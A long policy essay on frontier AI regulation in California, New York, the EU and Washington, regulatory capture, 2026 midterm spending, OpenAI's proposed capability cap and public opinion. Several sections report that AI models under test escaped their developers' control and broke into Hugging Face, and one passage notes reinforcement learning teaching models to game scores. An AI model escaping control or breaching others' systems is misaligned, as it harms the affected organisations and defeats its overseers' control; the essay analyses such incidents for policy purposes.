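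A law meant to protect jobs should say so openly, as Illinois's partly did, because a safety rule and a job rule need different evidence. Lawmakers should loosen a safety rule if driverless cars prove safer than human drivers. A job rule should depend on how many drivers it helps, how long they need to adjust and how much it burdens everyone else. If lawmakers call a job rule a safety measure, they may have to keep disputing good crash data to defend it.

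A government can also help drivers without keeping a safer car off the road. A charge of $1 on each of ten million driverless rides a year would raise $10 million, enough to pay 1,000 displaced drivers $10,000 each. Drivers might still prefer the operator rule, since $10,000 doesn't replace a year's income and a later government could cancel the payments. A larger charge, or a cap on driverless taxis that rises each year, would give them more protection while letting the service grow.

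## Rules for the most capable AI models, and who backs them

Laws on chatbots and driverless taxis mostly deal with harm to individuals. Rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models, aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with an AI's help or a system that escapes its developer's control. Of the few companies that train these models, some have asked for rules and others have resisted them. Critics accuse both groups of acting in their own interest.

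### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, won amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

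Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53, according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows two levels of duty:

- **Every frontier developer**, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, must publish basic facts about each new model and must not mislead people about catastrophic risks. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
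- **Large frontier developers**, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety plan and follow it. They have to summarize their risk assessments and outsiders' part in them, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from using their own models internally.

SB 53 requires each large company to write its own safety plan and lets the state penalize the company for not following it. Unlike American drug law, it doesn't set a safety standard or require approval before sale. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to face the law's full requirements.

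Ziosi (2026) defends this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen co-authors, arguing that the first law should produce evidence for later ones because rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Winshell (2025) is more critical, reporting in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the law. Both accounts may be right, because companies find it easiest to accept laws that mainly collect information.

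The law's first big test came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These definitions can exclude near misses, which officials could learn from before anyone is hurt.

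In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security. OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules, so it had an interest in making competitors do the same. As Sunstein's example of the safety feature suggests, that interest is no reason to reject the change, which would close a real gap.

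### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

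| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spend more than $100 million on computing to train a model | Frontier developers with revenue of about $500 million or more | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

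The figures for the original bill come mainly from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York kept one important advantage over California. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new office in the state's financial regulator with broad power to write further rules. The office could fix a bad definition without waiting for the legislature. Large developers will fund it, an arrangement the meat packers defeated in 1906. Peltzman's account suggests the office could also be captured, since companies will have years to influence its rules after the public has lost interest.

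Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Public anger had little direct part in writing these laws, but it helped preserve states' power to pass them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a plan to block state AI laws for ten years. City Journal, published by a free-market think tank that supported the plan, blames "popular backlash" for the defeat and cites a poll in which only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect. Governors and state attorneys general had also defended their states' powers, so the backlash probably wasn't the only cause.

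### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers added most of the duties on general-purpose models after ChatGPT showed how widely people might use them. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral.

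The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. DWT (2025) points out that Europe relies more on disclosure to regulators, while California requires companies to publish their reports. Public reports let outside researchers catch mistakes, but a company may tell a regulator things it would not publish.

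The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, compared with SB 53's $1 million penalty.

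### Washington's informal licensing

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary system for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

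Early access could improve safety if government experts find a dangerous ability before criminals do. But outsiders can't judge whether this happens, because as of early November the administration had refused to release information about the system, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. While Anthropic's models were off the market for almost three weeks, its competitors could sell to its customers. No public evidence shows that a competitor asked for this. Still, a company in Anthropic's position would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

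### Inquiries after the escapes

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches within days of OpenAI's. The Federal Trade Commission later confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It was using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, the same kind of authority it used against DoNotPay. The FTC can use that power to punish a company for misdescribing its safeguards, but it is an indirect way to require good ones.

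The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers this testing. If they are right, the European law has a gap much like California's, since the models escaped during tests and not after a release.

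The table gives a rough judgement of what drove each measure.

| Measure | Public anger | Expert advice | A particular incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Little | A great deal | None |
| RAISE Act | Little | Some, partly through California's law | None |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Some | A great deal | The release of ChatGPT |
| US executive order and export controls | Little sign of it | Unclear | Unclear |
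| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Some | Unclear | Safety incidents, including the escapes |
| European Commission inquiries | Little | Some | The escapes |

### The case that AI companies are capturing regulation

The R Street Institute sees AI safety campaigners as Yandle's Baptists, who don't need to conspire with the companies. The companies have influence because legislators know little about the technology and rely on them for details. The institute thinks leading developers have a strong motive to burden rivals with regulation because their market is so competitive. The technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

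R Street would rely on private arrangements such as insurance. An insurer loses money if it approves unsafe products, so it has a reason to check them. This incentive works well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes. An insurer with $20 billion goes bankrupt in a $20 billion disaster and loses no more if the damage reaches $1 trillion.

Critics direct the charge at Anthropic more than at any other company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges such accusations and answers that the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit.

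Some of Anthropic's positions do suit its business. It endorsed SB 53, and according to the bill's text, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Support for standards a company already meets is a common sign that a leading firm wants protection. Anthropic also favours limits on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese competitors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive says that the company and other safety advocates focused on transparency and export controls because nothing stronger seemed possible. That is plausible, given what had happened to SB 1047, but it doesn't separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

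The thresholds in SB 53 are better evidence. The law's most expensive duties don't apply to smaller companies, and one of its stated aims is to avoid burdening them. A company that wanted to keep newcomers out would want nearly the opposite, which is high fixed costs for everyone. If the full duties cost $5 million a year, they would burden the largest companies least, but they would be unlikely to stop any company that can afford to train a frontier model, since a single training run can cost more than $100 million.

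Under these exemptions, a laboratory with billions from investors but few customers could train a very dangerous model and escape most of SB 53's duties. New York's original threshold, based on the cost of training, would have covered such a laboratory. California's legislators accepted that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

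People move between these institutions too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works at Anthropic. Ziosi lists him as a co-author of the Carnegie report, along with an adviser who has gone to OpenAI and a writer who now works for the California office that receives incident reports. These moves make it harder for the public to find advice from people with no ties to the industry. They don't prove that anyone wrote a rule in exchange for a job, since companies and governments both need the few people who understand frontier AI.

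### Capture by keeping rules weak

Companies can also capture regulation by preventing it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would leave AI unregulated, produce weak rules, or overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. In 15 interviews, experts described companies influencing which issues policymakers discussed, and in 13 they described direct advocacy. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how often capture happens, but the answers suggest that the debate about Anthropic leaves out companies' efforts to prevent or weaken regulation.

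Companies can use safety research to argue against oversight. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technical claims about safety can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies, according to a summary of their study in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). For instance, a company might design a test, pass it, and then tell legislators that a law is unnecessary. The test may still be useful, but the company can change it or stop using it when it becomes inconvenient.

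Evidence on the industry's access to policymakers is mixed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But people with an industry background don't always share the industry's views. At one of the hearings, former employees of AI companies called for stricter rules.

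Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 written comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little sign that companies were using comments alone to overwhelm officials with technical information. But comments are the most public form of lobbying, and the study can't show what companies said in private meetings.

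Leading firms thus fall into at least two groups. Anthropic asks for binding rules on every frontier developer, including itself. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic's proposals have been poorly received outside the company. Meta has been much more hostile to rules. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, though Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it.

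OpenAI doesn't fit either group. It has asked California for a stronger law and told lawmakers that they have only a limited time to set lasting safeguards. But its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to a campaign for light regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the company's policy proposals that spring were a real improvement, but cited this lobbying as a reason for doubt.

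A company trying to avoid regulation would likely favour voluntary standards, long delays, and a federal law that cancels state rules without replacing them. So far, these are easier to find in American policy than attempts to shut out newcomers, and successful lobbying has mostly weakened bills on frontier AI models. That could change if Congress adopts the stricter rules Anthropic now wants, so those rules deserve closer scrutiny than SB 53 did.

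### The money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Its main opponent, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards.

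*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). A gift for other work can still free up money for campaigns, and Amodei himself gave $1 million to the super PACs.

Estimates of total spending by AI super PACs range from $72.3 million (Gage) to $79 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Gage's total includes a third group, populist organizations backed by technology workers and teachers' unions, which mainly attacked candidates close to the industry. By her count, groups that wanted stricter rules outspent Leading the Future's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

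Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered. The populist groups' eleven targets all lost too. These results could suggest that voters punished the AI industry, and local votes against data centers on the same day fit that interpretation.

But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and party explains the results at least as well as AI money does. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans. Of the nine general-election candidates Gage names as supported by Public First, all four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

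All candidates in a primary election belong to the same party, so party affiliation does not affect the result. The most expensive primary was in New York City, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

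The money may influence politicians more than voters. A legislator who saw Bores face $8 million in hostile advertising might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, even if the advertising didn't cause his defeat. But the industry seems to have learned that its support can be embarrassing. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the vote and says it will return in 2028.

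### OpenAI's proposed limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how capable their models could become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely word fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

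The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports company figures that put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and at about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, no company would pass the first limit until its monitoring of its models' behaviour met an agreed standard. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman present limits on superintelligence as a way to keep humans in charge.

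In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. It can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers never intended, which is one source of alignment risk.

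In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap might slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, he found that those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall. If this holds for leading companies, a year under the cap would bring about six months' worth of normal progress, plausibly four to nine. He doubts that the result would carry over exactly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods. Even so, a modest delay could be valuable if companies used it to improve their monitoring.

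Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Each company measures loss on its own private computer code, so a score of 0.76 at one company may not mean the same thing as 0.76 at another. OpenAI's essays don't name an outside body to check the numbers. Kaplan's proposal includes independent evaluators working inside the companies, which would make cheating harder. A practical improvement would be for an independent body to test every company's models on the same secret collection of text.

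The cap is hard to see as a simple attempt to shut out competitors. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, a leading company at 0.71 would have to stop almost at once, while a competitor at 0.75 could keep improving until it caught up. Pachocki also accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

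Other commercial benefits are possible. Every company would save money on large training runs, and those best at reinforcement learning would gain an advantage, though the published figures can't show which ones they are. A voluntary agreement might also persuade legislators that they don't need to act, much as DuPont preferred a moderate ozone treaty to a strict American law.

Anthropic has its own reasons to want a broader agreement, since a cap that ignored reinforcement learning might favour a competitor. But both companies have also held back their own work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed a delay of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further than OpenAI's plan by setting out principles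 for legislation. A law could bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and it would reduce the legal risk competitors take when they agree to hold back their products.

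## Would public anger at AI reduce catastrophic and alignment risks?

Most people who are angry about AI are angry about something other than catastrophe. Catastrophic risk means mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and alignment risk means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Their anger could still lead to laws that reduce these risks, much as a campaign about drug prices helped produce a law on whether drugs worked.

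### What Americans dislike about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited people was about two to one.

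Jobs are the most common worry in most polls. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71 percent of Pew's respondents expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent two years earlier. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and Coinlive reports that 64 percent feared job losses, 56 percent mental dependence on AI and 52 percent misinformation.

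Concern about electricity can outrank concern about jobs when pollsters offer it as an answer. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts, and 21 percent named job losses.

In September 2026, 74 percent of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of these polls ranks children's safety against the other worries, but the spread of chatbot safety laws suggests that legislators think voters care about it.

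Polls seem to conflict on how much the public worries about losing control of AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked threats to humanity's survival last among its concerns about AI.

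Both findings can be true, because a question about a single danger counts everyone who worries about it at all, while a ranking shows what people worry about most. Even people who fear a disaster often imagine a person causing it. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

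The midterm polls conflict in a similar way. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1 percent of respondents in post-election polling named AI as what drove their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The other figures in the table are from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026).

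| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How important AI data centers were | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, half of its sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, the other half | Whether those positions had any influence, and only then how much | 33% some influence |
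| TrueDot, national sample | The most important issue | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

NBC's respondents could call any number of issues important, and about 90 percent did so for both government corruption and the cost of living. A voter who called prices crucial and data centers a major factor would count towards NBC's 56 percent but not towards Cygnal's 1 percent.

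TrueDot's experiment is the most informative result, because it randomly assigned people to the two wordings. OpenAI paid for the poll, but that can't easily explain a 24-point gap between two halves of the same sample. When people could easily say that data centers had no influence on their vote, many did. The best reading is that perhaps a third of voters gave the issue some weight and very few put it first.

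Even that third may not have been voting about AI itself. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent chose electricity bills and 15 percent chose harm from AI.

The issue still got politicians' attention. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on hard-line opposition to data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to campaign against.

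### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics of AI safety campaigns fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits.

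Headlines about AI catastrophe made survey participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Concern about AI therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed amount that campaigners must compete for, at least during a survey.

The experiments are less reassuring about legislation. They didn't test whether anger over electricity bills distracts people from catastrophic risks, which is the bigger worry for AI safety campaigners in 2026. It is also easier for a survey participant to worry about several risks than for a legislature to address them all. A committee that spends its session on data center zoning may have no time left for frontier models.

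### What a law must do to reduce these risks

A law is unlikely to reduce catastrophic or alignment risk by much unless it meets four requirements:

1. **It binds the developers of the most capable models.** Weaker models are less likely to help someone build a biological weapon or to escape their developer's control.
2. **It acts before harm.** Fines and lawsuits come too late for a disaster that kills millions.
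3. **It covers models used only inside the company.** OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule that took effect at release would have come too late.
4. **It survives relocation abroad.** A catastrophe could spread from any country, so a law achieves little if a developer can move its training elsewhere and carry on.

The table applies these requirements to five measures. It assumes that government testing is compulsory, although the current American system is officially voluntary.

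| Measure | Binds the most capable developers? | Acts before a catastrophe? | Covers internal models? | Survives relocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center halt | Partly, by making computing power scarcer for everyone | Partly, by delaying new models without checking them | Partly, through the same shortage | No |
| Chatbot age rule | Only if they serve children | No | No | Yes, for companies with local users |
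| Driverless taxi operator rule | No | No | No | Yes, because the cars are local |
| Frontier disclosure law | Yes | Partly, since companies must publish safety plans but don't need approval | Partly, through summaries of the risks | Partly, while the company sells locally |
| Government testing before release | Yes | Yes, if the government can block a release | No | Partly, while the company sells locally |

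The chatbot and taxi rules do little to reduce catastrophic or alignment risks because they address other problems. That is no reason to oppose them, but their supporters shouldn't present them as protection against catastrophe.

A data center halt affects every model a company might train, released or not, which is an advantage over testing at release. But a developer can partly get around it by using its existing computers more efficiently.

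Disclosure and government testing do best, and combining them would fix some of their weaknesses. A law could require a company to test each frontier model, and give government experts access to it, before staff use it widely. Most developers want to sell in the United States and Europe, so they would have to follow those markets' rules wherever they trained their models. But a company could still avoid those rules by moving to another country and keeping a powerful model to itself. Preventing that would take an international agreement or control over the supply of chips.

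Even meeting all four requirements wouldn't guarantee a useful law. If the official tests missed a dangerous ability, passing them could falsely reassure people, as the federal meat stamp did for pork.

These scores are evidence against the view that public anger will solve the problem. The data center backlash has mostly produced zoning limits, electricity rules and pauses, while experts did most of the work on the frontier AI laws.

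### Should safety campaigners build a mass movement?

Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI safety advocates shouldn't try to build a mass movement. He was writing in 2025, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to alert the public. He thought arguments about losing control of AI were too complicated to attract a crowd, so a large movement would have to recruit people who cared about jobs, the environment or corporate power, and their concerns would eventually dominate it.

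He also thought a movement would be bad at changing its demands. Useful AI policy depends on details that keep changing, such as how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Campaigners who have spent years demanding one policy may see a revision as betrayal. A road safety movement can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but there is no similar way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

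Finally, Leicht warned that a movement could waste two advantages safety advocates already had. One was public support that politicians believed was genuine. He argued that the Senate's 99–1 vote to protect state AI laws might have gone differently if the laws' opponents could have blamed the public's anger on a paid campaign. The other was the credibility of experts, which would suffer whenever a protester did something foolish. He preferred narrow groups with their own members and causes, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child abuse images.

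Later events support much of this. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, but its name appeared in the coverage. Although safety campaigners didn't start the backlash, it has also settled on demands that do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

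One of Leicht's examples is now less convincing. He said that a movement built around a training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would already be making an unworkable demand. But the EU's AI Act still uses that threshold, and the Commission can revise it without a new law. A demand can stay useful if it names a purpose and lets an agency update the details.

Supporters of a broad movement reply that expert lobbying is too weak on its own. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety advocates would never match the industry's money and influence unless they joined with other constituencies. He argued that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants campaigners to approach people who are already worried about their children or a nearby data center, and to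 present extinction as part of the same problem.

Some evidence supports their view. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco about the race to build superintelligence drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. California's SB 1047, which experts had supported, was vetoed, and the bill that succeeded, SB 53, required less. The Senate vote that Leicht cites also depended on popular pressure.

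Sherman's own career shows the danger. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him but soon parted ways with him after clips emerged of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

The dispute has narrowed since Leicht wrote, because a mass backlash now exists whether or not safety campaigners wanted one. They can't take charge of it, so his warning about losing control of a movement is less relevant now. His advice about narrow groups still seems sound. A parents' group that asks for independent audits or a union that asks for incident reports can support a useful legal clause without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

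### Can governments be trusted with long-term risks?

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments would do much good even with public support. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live outside any one country, and much of the harm would come after the next election. He expects politicians to neglect such risks, as they have neglected public debt and climate change, and to protect organized groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.

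Tabarrok also thinks governments would restrict civilian AI while racing to build military versions, as they did with nuclear technology. Even a successful campaign could end up harming its own cause. American environmentalists won strict review requirements in the 1970s, and he says these now slow solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions.

In his most memorable example, from a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's description of superhuman AI as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

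Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that supporters of regulation already know it often fails, but support it because they think unregulated development of human-level AI would be even more dangerous. He compared this to operating on a patient who would probably die without surgery. He would not campaign for "more regulation" in general, because that could easily produce rules that exempt the largest companies.

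Kokotajlo's minimum proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals and limits each system is supposed to have, and why they believe it has them. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project for the most advanced research.

Richard Ngo, who also used to work at OpenAI, objected that drastic rules could themselves cause a catastrophe, by helping to create a totalitarian state or by giving control of alignment to officials who are worse at it than the companies. His objection is a good reason to avoid giving one agency complete control, but it hardly applies to public reporting.

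Tabarrok was too pessimistic about what governments would consider. He wrote that no government was close to regulating misalignment, but the following year California passed a law that covers loss of control. The Montreal Protocol also shows that governments can act on a global, long-term danger, although replacing CFCs was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI would be. His prediction about organized groups has held up better, as the Teamsters' campaigns for human operators show.

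Public reporting addresses both sides' concerns unusually well. It helps even if regulators are slow or biased, because researchers, journalists and competitors can read the reports too. Some details would have to stay secret, since a detailed description of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a different case against drastic limits. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. To prepare for harm, they would make society more resilient, with stronger cyberdefences, better protection against biological attacks, and more reporting and research on what AI is doing. They argue that restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the restriction failed.

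Resilience has a practical advantage, because secure software resists an attack whichever country the attacker's model comes from. It works best against misuse by people, which most Americans fear more than alignment risk. It works less well against alignment risk, since a sufficiently capable model might find flaws faster than defenders could fix them. The July escapes also suggest that harm can begin during testing, before society has had time to adapt. A government could improve defences and test frontier models at the same time, so the two approaches conflict only when lawmakers consider a ban or a long halt.

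### How anger could lead to useful laws

Lawmakers could add a safety clause to a bill that is already popular. For example, a data center bill could require any company that trains frontier models at a new site to report what its unreleased models can do. Voters might support such a requirement less strongly on its own. Lundry found that local bans on data centers of any size won an average of 78 percent of the vote in November, while five measures that set procedures without mentioning data centers averaged only 51 percent. Five local votes are weak evidence, but they are relevant because frontier safety laws also consist mostly of procedures.

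This approach is vulnerable because legislators trade clauses away. If voters really do rank existential risk last, a negotiator who needs a few more votes will probably drop the frontier clause first. The clause would also need its own deadline and enforcement, or it would lapse when the dispute over electricity ended.

Anger could also delay AI development and give safety researchers more time. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett offered a rough way to judge whether a delay is worthwhile. About 0.7 percent of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all those deaths, a one-year pause would mean that about that many people die who could have been saved, so the pause would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, a three-week delay would need to lower that chance by about 0.04 points.

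Barnett's measure probably exaggerates the harm of a pause, since even a very capable AI could not end most deaths at once. It also leaves out other harms, such as lost income or the chance that a more reckless country catches up. Kokotajlo thought a one-year pause would reduce the risk by at least ten percentage points if it came just as AI reached human level. Barnett was unconvinced that researchers would achieve so much in a year, and his figure and Kokotajlo's are both guesses.

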